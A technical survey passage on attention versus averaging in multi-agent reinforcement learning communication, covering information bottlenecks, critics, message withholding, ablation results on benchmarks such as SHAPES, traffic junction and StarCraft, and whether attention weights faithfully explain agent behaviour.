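An information bottleneck charges the network for the information in a vector, so that only content worth its cost survives. The network outputs a mean $\mu_d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ for each coordinate $d$, and draws the actual number at random from that normal distribution. The penalty is the divergence from a fixed distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$:

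$$\frac12\sum_d\left(\frac{\sigma_d^2+\mu_d^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_d^2}\right)$$

If $\sigma_0 = 1$, a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. A more precise coordinate, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, adds 3.8. Training keeps it precise only if that reduces the rest of the loss enough to offset the penalty.

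Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use two such penalties in a system called HIBCG:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda_A \sum_l \mathrm{AIB}^{(l)} + \lambda_X\, \mathrm{XIB}$$

The AIB terms penalize information in the links of each layer $l$, and they penalize links between groups of agents more heavily than links within them. The XIB term penalizes message content. It acts on each agent's vector after the agents have combined their messages, so it limits what the receiver keeps rather than what senders transmit. It still affects senders through $g_i$, because the receiver's network passes back less gradient for details it discards.

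On a StarCraft map with three types of unit, the content bottleneck alone raised the win rate from 48.8% to 75.5%. The standard deviation between runs fell from 33 points to 8, so much of the gain may come from fewer failed runs. Adding a link penalty that treated all links alike reduced the win rate to 54.2%, while the full system with its group-specific penalty reached 81.4%. On an easier map, the content bottleneck made no difference. In a 36-agent battle, the average return fell from 1.63 to 1.43, a small change given standard deviations of about 1.8. HIBCG weights links with learned gates instead of a softmax over messages, so these results are only indirect evidence about attention.

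A bottleneck can also remove useful content. Duan and colleagues prove that the compressed vector keeps information about the best joint action if the temporal-difference loss is below about $\Delta^2/(4K)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in value between the best joint action and any other, and $K$ is the number of joint actions. With ten agents that each have ten actions, $K$ is ten billion, so for a gap of 1 the loss would have to be below $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$. In practice, then, the support for the method comes from the experiments.

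### What the critic contributes

All the message gradients start from $g_i$, and in actor-critic training the critic determines much of it. If $A_i$ is the advantage the critic assigns to agent $i$'s action, the policy loss gives

$$g_i = -A_i\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_i(a_i)}{\partial c_i}$$

A bad estimate of $A_i$ therefore also gives bad corrections to the agents that sent messages to agent $i$. This is a particular risk when the whole team shares one reward, because of the credit assignment problem.

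Su, Adams and Beling (2020), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication*, combine attention-weighted messages with COMA, an existing method for dividing credit. A central critic compares the chosen action with the average over what the same agent might have done, while the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stay fixed:

$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\, Q\big(s,(a',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

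Suppose a car brakes 80% of the time, and the critic estimates a return of 5 for braking and −5 for driving on. The average is 3, so the advantage of braking is 2. If a crash elsewhere lowers both estimates by 10, the average falls to −7 but the advantage is still 2. If training used the estimated return for braking, now −5, instead of the advantage, it would make braking less likely and push the senders' messages in the wrong direction. Su and colleagues report that their system did better than COMA, whose agents don't communicate.

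Attention can also go inside the critic. Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a system known as MAAC. To judge agent $i$'s action, its critic encodes every agent's observation and action, computes a query from agent $i$'s encoding and keys from the others', and takes a weighted average:

$$Q_i = f_i\big(x_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\big)$$

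Here $x_i$ encodes agent $i$'s own observation and action, $v_j$ is computed from those of agent $j$, and $f_i$ is a small network. All agents share the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. The critic uses the same kind of counterfactual comparison as COMA.

The formulas resemble TarMAC's, but no agent learns to send messages. The gradient of the critic's loss trains the critic's own encoders, and each policy takes only its agent's observation as input. After training, the agents act without the critic or any messages. A soccer defender trained this way gets better feedback because the critic can attend to the player with the ball, but the defender still can't detect an attacker outside its own view.

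This approach suits teams that need coordinated habits and have no communication link. It can't replace messages if an agent needs a teammate's latest observations during the episode.

### When agents learn to withhold

Even in a fully cooperative team, agents can help by staying silent when their messages would distract others. Agents with partly conflicting interests may also want to withhold information. Das and colleagues point out that soft attention is poorly suited to this, because it gives every message some weight and so always leaks part of the sender's state. A low weight shrinks a message but doesn't necessarily make it unreadable. On the hard traffic junction task, Das and colleagues found that messages of one real number worked almost as well as messages of 64. TarMAC also broadcasts every message in full.

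The gradient is another obstacle when each agent learns from its own reward, because $\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,g_i$ then combines the gradients of the receivers' losses. Backpropagation trains the sender to produce messages that help the receivers, even if this lowers the sender's own reward. That reward affects the message only indirectly, for instance through the weight the sender gives its own message or through the policy that shares its hidden state.

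In IC3Net, each agent has a gate that determines whether it sends its current message or stays silent. At each step, the agent samples this choice from its policy, just as it samples its moves, and training adjusts the choice according to the agent's own reward. The gate does not change the message's content, though an agent with opposed interests might also learn to mislead.

In the mixed-motive version of predator-prey, a predator that has reached the prey gains 0.05 per step until all the others have arrived or time runs out. Suppose the limit is 80 steps and one predator arrives at step 20. It earns a total of 1 if it reports the location and the last of the others arrives at step 40, but 3 if it stays silent and they never arrive. The first predator therefore has an incentive to withhold the location, even though the same information would have helped it while it was still searching.

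Das and colleagues replaced IC3Net's averaging with TarMAC's attention and kept the rest of the system the same. The table gives the average number of steps per episode after training.

| System | 3 predators | 5 predators | 10 predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| IC3Net | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC | 8.3 | 12.7 | 41.7 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC, two rounds | 7.2 | not reported | 35.6 |

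With ten predators, attention shortened the average search by about 11 steps, and a second round of messages shortened it by another 6. The benefit of the second round is uncertain, because the margins of error were 5.8 steps for one round and 4.0 for two, from three training runs each. The comparison also lacks a version of IC3Net that averages messages twice. CommNet's search was much slower than IC3Net's, but the gate may not explain all of that difference, because the two systems' rewards also differ.

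These numbers measure how quickly the predators gather, not how often they withhold information. Faster gathering suggests that they still shared the prey's location often enough, despite the first predator's incentive to withhold it. Recording how often the gate closed after a predator reached the prey would show whether it had learned to withhold the location selfishly.

When messages go through a softmax, an agent whose gate is closed can still take weight from the others' messages. BEPAL, for example, multiplies the message by 0 when the gate is closed, and the receiver computes the key from the result. The score is then 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight. Dropped links have the same effect in GA-Comm.

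## Measuring whether attention improves on averaging

To test whether attention improves on averaging, an experimenter can replace a system's attention weights with equal ones and leave everything else unchanged. Few papers do this. Most compare whole systems that also differ in their critics, rewards, graphs or number of rounds, so any of these differences could explain a higher score.

### The comparison that answers the question

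Setting every attention score to 0 replaces attention with averaging, because each of a receiver's $n$ messages then gets a weight of $1/n$. The network, the graph and the number of rounds stay the same. Both versions need to be trained from scratch, because senders adapt their messages to the way receivers combine them. Settings such as the learning rate also need to be tuned separately for each version.

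A third version without any messages shows how much communication helps in the task. If agents do just as well without messages, no aggregation rule can help much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, also recommends testing the system with messages removed, delayed, corrupted or restricted. If the attention version uses two rounds of communication, the averaging version must also use two.

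Scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The standard error of an average score is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. For a difference between two versions, trained independently, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{attention}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{mean}}^2}$$

A difference smaller than about two of these standard errors could easily be due to chance, and with only five runs per version the threshold should be a bit higher.

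Attention can always reproduce a mean by giving every message the same score. So when attention does worse than averaging in a fair comparison, the cause is the training, not a limit on what the network can compute.

### TarMAC's ablations

Das and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2019, comparing TarMAC with a version that averages messages and one without communication. In SHAPES, the grid search described earlier, four agents looked for coloured shapes. In House3D, which simulates house interiors, four agents with first-person cameras all had to reach a fireplace. The table gives success rates with standard errors from five runs.

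| Task | No messages | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30×30 grid, all seek red | 95.3 ± 2.8% | 99.7 ± 0.8% | 99.8 ± 0.9% |
| SHAPES, 50×50 grid, all seek red | 83.6 ± 3.3% | 89.5 ± 1.4% | 89.5 ± 1.7% |
| SHAPES, 50×50 grid, different goals | 69.1 ± 4.6% | 82.4 ± 2.1% | 85.8 ± 2.5% |
| House3D, all seek a fireplace | 62.1 ± 5.3% | 64.3 ± 2.3% | 68.9 ± 1.1% |

The SHAPES results barely support the pattern that theory suggests. When all four agents want red, a report of red is useful to everyone, and attention adds nothing over averaging. When the agents have different goals, each needs to hear about its own colour, and attention scores 3.4 points higher than averaging, but the standard error of that difference is 3.3 points. Communication itself had a much larger effect, with averaging scoring 13.3 points higher than no communication.

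House3D fits less well, because attention was 4.6 points ahead even though all the agents had the same goal. That lead is 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive. Attention also shortened the average search from 101.3 steps to 82.5. Even with a shared goal, some messages may be more useful than others when the agents start in different rooms and only some of them have seen the fireplace.

### A second round of messages

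TarMAC's best-known result comes from the hard version of the traffic junction task, which has up to 20 cars. Cars without communication had a success rate of 74.1%, CommNet reached 78.9% and TarMAC reached 84.6%. With a second round of messages before each action, TarMAC reached 97.1%.

CommNet differs from TarMAC in more than attention. Das and colleagues list it as trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, while TarMAC is trained with a central critic. The 5.7-point gap between them, about 1.2 standard errors, therefore doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Within TarMAC, a second round of communication added 12.5 points, or 3.5 standard errors. The strongest evidence in this experiment is therefore for more communication, and no version tested averages twice. A third round brought no further gain. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) still describes the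 trade-off between one round and several as underexplored.

### The same swap in IC3Net

The IC3Net experiment in the previous section is a cleaner test than the CommNet comparison, because Das and colleagues replaced only the averaging. In 2021, Niu and colleagues reran both versions of IC3Net as baselines for MAGIC, this time on more tasks and with five seeds.

| Task | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|
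| Junction, up to 5 cars (success) | 97.8 ± 1.0% | 84.8 ± 4.5% |
| Junction, up to 10 cars (success) | 96.0 ± 0.7% | 95.5 ± 1.3% |
| Junction, up to 20 cars (success) | 85.4 ± 2.5% | 88.1 ± 1.9% |
| 5 predators (steps, lower is better) | 15.6 ± 0.4 | 13.3 ± 0.1 |
| 10 predators (steps, lower is better) | 55.1 ± 4.8 | 36.2 ± 1.0 |
| Football, three attackers (success) | 70.0 ± 9.8% | 73.5 ± 8.3% |

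Attention clearly improved performance with ten predators and reduced it on the easiest junction. On the other two junctions and in football, the differences are within the noise. The large gain with ten predators is consistent with averaging diluting useful messages, since a predator that finds the prey supplies only a ninth of the average each teammate receives. However, the grid was also four times as large as with five predators, which makes the prey harder to find.

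Even the clear gains may not come entirely from attention. With five predators, the averaging version needed 15.6 steps in Niu and colleagues' experiments but only 13.0 in Das and colleagues', where attention saved a quarter of a step. Most of the apparent gain with five predators thus comes from a weaker baseline. With ten predators, the attention version needed 36.2 steps, close to the 35.6 that Das and colleagues reported for two rounds, compared with 41.7 for one. If Niu and colleagues used two rounds for attention, part of the gain with ten predators comes from the extra round.

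### DGN with a mean kernel

The largest gain from attention in a direct ablation comes from DGN, whose agents exchange messages with three neighbours. Jiang and colleagues replaced its attention with a mean and left out the penalty on changing weights in both versions. In the battle game from the previous section, the mean reward was 0.84 with attention and 0.50 with averaging. The agents that averaged fought more cautiously, killing 121 enemies and losing 84 of their own, compared with 208 and 101 for the agents with attention.

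This supports attention, but each version had only three training runs, and the reported scores have no margins of error. Switching to equal weights also removes the benefit of having eight attention heads, because each head then computes a linear transformation of the same average. The receiver gets one blend of its neighbours' messages instead of eight. A version with a single attention head would show whether the gain comes from unequal weights or from having several blends.

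CommNet also averages messages, but it scored 0.03 in the same game, 0.47 below DGN with a mean. That gap is larger than the 0.34 that attention added. DGN restricts messages to neighbours and gives the policy separate summaries from each layer, and these choices seem to matter at least as much as the attention weights.

In the jungle game, where agents can share food or attack each other, DGN had a mean reward of 0.66, compared with 0.30 for CommNet and 0.24 for agents that learned independently. It also had 1.14 attacks between agents, compared with 5.44 for CommNet. These figures compare whole systems, but the ablation's learning curves also show attention doing better than the mean, both in jungle and in the packet-routing task. As described earlier, DGN did worse in jungle when each agent had four neighbours instead of three, so attention didn't always keep extra messages from hurting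 performance.

### Larger teams without retraining

A policy that works in a larger team than the one it was trained in saves a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues tested this in packet routing, where the agents are the packets, by training with 20 packets and then adding more without retraining. The table gives the average delay in time steps. In the mean-field method, each agent considers its neighbours' average action. Under the shortest-path rule, packets wait whenever a link is full.

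| Packets | DGN | Mean-field method | CommNet | Shortest-path rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 8.7 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 13.7 |
| 60 | 12.6 | 15.5 | 27.0 | 14.7 |

DGN was the fastest learned method throughout, and the shortest-path rule overtook it only beyond 140 packets. Jiang and colleagues explain that the network was then completely congested, so DGN's attempts to find better routes only added delay.

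This shows that DGN transfers, but not that attention is the reason, because the transfer test didn't include a version of DGN that replaces attention with a mean. From 20 packets to 60, DGN's delay rose by 58% and that of CommNet, which averages messages, by 45%. CommNet therefore degraded less in relative terms, though its delay was already much higher at 20 packets.

*Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) compares the two kinds of layer by transferring policies from a smaller railway network to one with 349 nodes. One policy used a graph transformer, which has attention, and the other used plain graph convolution, which doesn't learn a separate weight for each message. Without further training, both did about as well as a system that had trained on the large network for roughly seven days. The graph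 transformer was only slightly ahead of the graph convolution. Parameter sharing and a local graph may therefore be enough for transfer, at least when the structure of the network already determines which nodes matter to each other.

### What MAGIC's percentages measure

Niu and colleagues report that MAGIC increased reward by about 10.5% in their hardest task and communicated 27.4% more efficiently than its competitors. The task was simulated football, where only goals earned a reward. MAGIC scored in 98.2% of episodes and GA-Comm, the next best system, in 88.8%. GA-Comm also uses attention, so the 10.5% is one attention system's gain over another.

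MAGIC's lead over systems that average messages was much larger, with CommNet at 59.2% and IC3Net at 70.0%. But adding attention to IC3Net raised its rate by only 3.5 points, which suggests that most of MAGIC's lead comes from its other components. None of these comparisons replaces MAGIC's own attention with a mean.

The efficiency figure comes from a small predator-prey task with three predators and three seeds. Niu and colleagues counted how many steps communication saved each system and divided this by the density of its graph. MAGIC saved 7.6 steps at a density of 0.644, for a ratio of 11.7. GA-Comm's ratio was 11.4, so MAGIC was only 3% more efficient. The 27.4% appears to be the average of MAGIC's gains over four systems, the largest by far being 69% over IC3Net with TarMAC's attention. Adding that attention to IC3Net, which averages messages, made communication less efficient on this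 measure, because the combined system used more links and still needed slightly more steps than plain IC3Net.

### A task in which averaging wins

Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, made almost exactly the comparison described above. They compared a mean with dot-product attention in the same small network, using one round of messages, 16 numbers per message and five seeds. Each agent received one of two labels, drawn from a larger pool, and had to state how many other agents had the same label. Each episode lasted one step.

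With three agents and a pool of three or eight labels, both attention and the mean solved the task. As the pool grew, attention fell behind. Its score was 12.6% lower with 24 labels than with three, while the mean's score fell by 0.7%. Vanneste and colleagues had expected the opposite, because 16 numbers cannot give each of 24 labels its own coordinate. But the agents that averaged learned a partly exponential, partly logarithmic encoding that preserved the relevant information. The mean also did better than attention when the number of agents grew.

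The task suits averaging unusually well. Every message counts equally towards the answer, so there is nothing to filter out, and a receiver that knows the size of the team can work out the count from the proportions. Attention could also have averaged the messages by scoring them equally, but it had to learn to do so. Vanneste and colleagues had predicted that attention's extra parameters would slow training. Their result suggests that attention doesn't reliably learn to average when averaging is best.

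### MACTAS: attention against no messages

Newer systems use larger attention modules. *MACTAS* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025) passes all the agents' internal vectors through a Transformer encoder, the architecture behind many language models, and adds the result to each agent's own vector. It works with any value decomposition method, a type of Q-learning that trains agents by combining their separate values into one team value.

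The main tests used nine maps from SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark that changes the units and starting positions in every episode. Wojtala and colleagues combined MACTAS with three decomposition methods and ran each combination with five seeds. They compared these combinations with the same decomposition methods without messages, with MAIC, which models teammates, and with MASIA, which uses attention and also learns to reconstruct the global state.

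MACTAS had a higher average win rate than the silent agents in 26 of the 27 combinations, by 8.8 points on average. Many individual differences are smaller than the spread between runs. On a map with five zerg units on each side, for example, one decomposition method won 50.0% of games with MACTAS (standard deviation 6.6 points) and 45.0% without it (11.8 points). The consistency across combinations is better evidence that communication helps than any single result, but it is not evidence that attention improves on averaging.

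The gains were larger on two of the hardest maps of the original benchmark. On one of them, MACTAS won 86.9% of games, MAIC 56.9% and the silent agents 20.0%. On three easier maps, MAIC and MASIA both averaged higher than MACTAS. In Hallway, where three agents must reach the same position at the same time, MACTAS and MASIA won every game, while MAIC and the silent agents almost never won. MASIA's success there makes attention a plausible explanation for the difference from MAIC, but MAIC's messages also differ in form.

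Wojtala and colleagues ran several ablations, but none replaced the attention with a mean. When they fixed the units and starting positions on two maps, MASIA came close to MACTAS, so MACTAS owed much of its advantage on those maps to handling varied conditions better. Removing the connection that carries each agent's own vector past the Transformer cut the win rate on one hard map from 88.8% to 59.4%, though the second figure has a standard deviation of 33.2 points. The number of Transformer parameters in MACTAS doesn't depend on team size, but the researchers trained separately on each map, so the experiments don't show whether it transfers to larger teams.

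### SACHI: an ablation with equal parameters

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating attention. Its system, also called SACHI, passes the agents' vectors through two graph transformer layers with query-key scores before each agent estimates the value of its actions. In a comparison with twelve other methods on five small cooperative or mixed tasks, again with five seeds, SACHI came first or second on every task.

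Most of those methods don't pass information between agents when they act, so beating them shows that the information is useful. DGN uses dot-product attention, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as giving all neighbours equal weight, so comparing SACHI with it doesn't test attention against averaging. The two scored almost the same on four of the five tasks. DICG's scores depend on both the sender and the receiver, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as scoring only the sender.

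In an ablation, Gupta and colleagues replaced SACHI's layers with alternatives with the same number of parameters. In the task, Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target. The return was about −26 for the graph transformer, −30 for the original GAT, −35 for plain graph convolution and −40 for a network without message passing. They conclude that performance improves as the weights depend more on the content of both vectors.

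The order rules out extra parameters as the explanation. But with two agents, each receiver has only one teammate, so the experiment can't test whether attention picks the right sender. At most, the weights determine how much of that teammate's message to mix with the agent's own. SACHI's layers also process the receiver's own vector through a separate matrix, which standard GAT and graph convolution layers lack. This alone could help when there is only one other agent. In a related test on the same task, versions with one or four heads had standard-error bands about 20 points wide, which is more than the 14-point gap between the best and worst of the four designs.

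Longer training also narrowed SACHI's lead, which mostly reflected faster learning rather than a better policy. After 2 million steps, SACHI scored −25.4 and DICG −35.0. After 10 million, they scored −22.2 and −22.9. Over the same period, QMIX, which has no message passing, improved from −28.8 to −23.8.

### Other explanations for a gain

Das and colleagues ran each version five times in SHAPES with different goals, which is too few. Bringing the standard error down to half of the 3.4-point difference would take about 19 runs of each. Papers also report uncertainty differently, with Wojtala and colleagues giving standard deviations and Das and colleagues giving standard errors. For five runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times as large as the standard error, so the same results could have overlapping intervals in one paper but not in the other.

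Extra parameters are unlikely to explain TarMAC's results, because its keys and queries add only about 4,100 parameters, while each agent's recurrent network has more than 60,000. They could matter more in MACTAS, where three Transformer layers have roughly 246,000 parameters, about ten times as many as the recurrent layer they are attached to. A fair control would keep the whole Transformer and fix its attention weights to be equal.

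**Weak baselines.** CommNet's success rate on the hard junction is 50.2% in Singh and colleagues' experiments, 66.7% in Niu and colleagues' and 78.9% in Das and colleagues'. Differences in how far the cars can see explain some of this range, but it is five times the gap between CommNet and one-round TarMAC, so a paper's choice of implementation can matter more than its choice of aggregation. Failed runs can also weaken a baseline. In the MACTAS experiments, five runs of MAIC with one decomposition method failed with numerical errors and were each counted as a win rate of 0%.

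### When attention pays

The evidence for attention is strongest in tasks where a receiver hears several teammates but only some of them matter at a given moment. Attention shows large gains over averaging in two such tasks, the battle game and the one where ten predators search for one prey. The theoretical case for attention is also strong when teammates need different information, but the only direct evidence is the uncertain difference in SHAPES. A small team with a shared goal can start with averaging, as can a team whose task depends equally on every message. If the agents have time for a second round of messages, it is worth trying before a more elaborate score function.

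These conditions fit the broader conclusion of *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, that no communication method is best for every problem.

Where averaging falls short, methods other than attention can also help. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compares ways to combine vectors that describe how other agents behave. These vectors are not messages, but they pose the same aggregation problem. On a measure of how easily opponents could exploit the agents, where lower is better, attention scored 1.37 and a mean scored 1.78. About half of that gap came from attention's larger training budget, since attention scored 1.57 with the same budget as the mean. A recurrent network that read the vectors in sequence was competitive in easier conditions but erratic in the hardest one, where it scored 1.99 ± 1.50 and attention scored 1.16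 ± 0.20. The paper therefore credits the gain to adaptive aggregation in general and identifies stability as attention's particular advantage.

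## Checking whether the weights show which messages mattered

Even when attention improves a team's results, its weights may not show which messages changed what an agent did, because several steps lie between a high weight and a different action. The weights are easy to mistake for a measure of influence because they are positive, sum to 1 and each belong to a particular sender.

### Weight, contribution and effect

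A message's contribution and effect matter as well as its weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The contribution is the size of what the message adds to the aggregate, $\|\alpha_{ij} v_j\|$, so it also depends on the length of the value vector. The effect is how much the receiver's action changes if the message is removed.

A message of size 1 with a weight of 0.9 contributes 0.9 to the aggregate, while a message of size 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 2. The second message therefore contributes more than twice as much, with a ninth of the weight.

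Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both the attention weights and the sizes of the vectors they multiply in BERT, an early Transformer language model. In the attention head with the widest spread, vector sizes ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very high weights to the marker that separates two passages of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be small where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it contributes little. They take this as support for the idea that attending to the marker is a way to collect almost nothing. Cooperating agents could also learn to give high weights to messages that contribute little, because softmax makes each receiver's weights sum to one even when no message is useful.

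The effect also depends on what the receiver's network does with the aggregate. Suppose a car gives a weight of 0.9 to the message $(0,1)$ and 0.1 to the message $(20,0)$, so its aggregate is $(2, 0.9)$, and it brakes whenever the second number is above 0.5. If $(0,1)$ is removed, softmax gives all the weight to the other message, the aggregate becomes $(20,0)$ and the car doesn't brake. If $(20,0)$ is removed, the aggregate becomes $(0,1)$ and the car still brakes. The message that matters is therefore the one with the larger weight, even though the other makes the larger contribution. If the car instead braked when the first number was above 1, the message that matters would be $(20,0)$, although the weights and contributions would be the same.

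In general, removing message $j$ and letting softmax redistribute its weight changes the aggregate by

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,(c_i - v_j)$$

A message that equals the aggregate therefore has no effect, however high its weight. Duplicate messages cause a similar problem. Suppose two predators report the same position for the prey, each with a weight of 0.45, and a third message has the remaining 0.1. If one report is removed, the other's weight rises to 0.82, so the aggregate hardly changes. Removing both would change it noticeably, but a test that removes one message at a time would indicate that neither mattered.

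### Several rounds mix the messages

A message can influence an agent that gives its sender no weight, because it can pass through other agents, with the weights multiplying at each step. If agent B gives agent C a weight of 0.8 in the first round, and agent A gives B a weight of 0.9 in the second, C's message makes up 0.72 of A's aggregate even if A gives C no weight.

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, account for this by adding up all the paths on which a link appears. In their example, a node in a two-layer GAT gives a neighbour a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, where it also gives its own vector a weight of 0.25. The link from the neighbour therefore counts once directly, with 0.25, and once through the node's own vector, with $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$, for a total of 0.475.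 The common practice of averaging the two layers' weights would give 0.575 and overstate the first layer, because most of what that layer collected never reaches the output. Shin and colleagues report that their scores match the behaviour of trained networks much better than the averages do.

Many networks also add each agent's own vector back after the attention layer, as MACTAS does. A method called attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), handles this by mixing each layer's matrix of weights $A$ with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplying the results across layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) gives the mixture as

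$$\hat A = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout gives equal shares to the attention weights and the residual connection, so a weight of 0.9 on a teammate counts as 0.45. In language models, rollout agreed better than the raw weights did with a test that blanks out each input and measures the change in the output. The equal split is an assumption, and rollout ignores the sizes of the value vectors and the nonlinear steps between layers.

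Agents with memory also relay messages over time, so in TarMAC a message from agent 2 that gets a weight of 0.8 may contain something agent 3 reported five steps ago. Multiplying the weights across the rounds of a single time step can't show this.

### What pictures of attention can show

The best-known case for interpreting the attention weights comes from TarMAC. Das and colleagues mapped where cars in the hard traffic junction task braked and where other cars attended to them. Cars tended to brake just before or on entering a junction, and they received the most attention in the inner part of the grid, after the first junction and before the second. Das and colleagues find this intuitive because cars there have the observations most relevant to avoiding collisions.

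The TarMAC paper also compares the number of cars present with the number that received an attention weight above 0.1. The rank correlation was 0.49, and it rose to 0.53 when one curve was shifted by three time steps to allow for the time news of a change takes to spread. The paper concludes that TarMAC adapts to the size of the team.

This correlation is weak evidence, because some of it would appear whatever the agents had learned. A car can't attend to more cars than there are. When the softmax covers nine or fewer cars, equal weights are all above 0.1, so plain averaging would produce a perfect correlation in that range. Das and colleagues don't report the correlation for untrained or equal weights, which would show how much of the 0.49 comes from learning.

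The pictures from the SHAPES task are more specific. When agent 4 moved over a red shape, the two agents looking for red began attending to agent 4. Six steps later agent 1 found red, and both shifted their attention to agent 1. The timing is consistent with attention following useful information, but this is one episode, and the pictures don't show whether either agent would have moved differently without the messages.

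In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication through Structured Attentive Reasoning* (2020), Rangwala and Williams introduced SARNet, which adds a separate memory to TarMAC-style attention. They plotted one agent's attention weights alongside its distance from its teammates in a task where six agents had to occupy six landmarks without colliding. The SARNet agent attended mostly to itself at first and then to teammates that were coming closer, while the TarMAC agent attended more to teammates that were farther away. Once the agents had settled, both methods weighted all agents about equally.

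Rangwala and Williams credit this difference for SARNet's lower number of collisions, 11.2 per episode against 16.3 for TarMAC. Attending to approaching agents is a sensible way to avoid collisions, but SARNet's memory also affects how it uses the messages, and the plots can't separate the two effects. Agents that didn't communicate had 12.1 collisions, and their reward was within the margin of error of SARNet's. So with six agents, the messages may have made little difference, even if the weights look sensible. The case for communication was stronger with ten agents, where SARNet had 14.5 collisions and the silent agents had 20.8.

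*Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) shows one agent's attention weights at three moments of an episode with five agents. When the agent had no links, all the other agents had equal weights. Later, agents within range had higher weights, but so did agent 2, which had no link to the receiver. The paper's explanation is that the network also learned to attend to agents it hears from often. That may be right, but an explanation that allows for both closeness and frequent contact can fit many patterns of weights, and three moments are too few to test it.

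All these pictures show that the weights vary with something a person finds relevant, such as distance or colour. That helps in forming a hypothesis or spotting a fault, such as a receiver that attends only to itself. The pictures don't show that the receiver's action depended on the message. A car might attend to a nearby car's message and brake because of that car, but if it can see the other car, it might have braked without the message.

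### The dispute in language processing

Language researchers debated in 2019 whether attention weights show which inputs mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify text using an attention-weighted average of a recurrent encoder's outputs. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient of the network's output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they left the word out.

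The weights agreed only modestly with the gradients, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 on two sets of film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlations on the same datasets rose to between 0.65 and 0.7. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder lowered the correlations, because it mixes information from the whole text into every position before attention is applied. Recurrent agents that exchange messages over several rounds mix information in a similar way.

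Jain and Wallace also changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to the word "waste". A very different set of weights, which favoured the word "was", produced the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that if such different weights lead to the same answer, the original weights can't be the reason for it. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as patients whom the network classified as diabetic, where a few words provided most of the evidence.

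Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained network's attention weights can't be set freely, because they come from parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. This matters most when the output is a single number, since 179 words can be combined in many ways to give the same number.

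"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed several tests of whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. In the first, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the network with equal attention weights. On two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped these datasets, because weights that a network doesn't need can't explain much. On the diabetes data the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did help there.

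Wiegreffe and Pinter next gave the trained weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes data, it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The trained weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks that made nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, but the simpler network usually performed poorly with those weights. They conclude that the weights' value as an explanation depends on whether the explanation has to be plausible to a person or faithful to what the network did. Their results leave open the possibility that the weights provide plausible explanations, but give reason for caution about treating them as faithful ones.

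*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that Serrano and Smith changed attention weights and found that the inputs with the highest weights were often not the ones that mattered most to the prediction. It also reports that other researchers found a way to produce deliberately deceptive weights. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the debate eventually led researchers to stop treating the weights as explanations and to intervene in the network instead.

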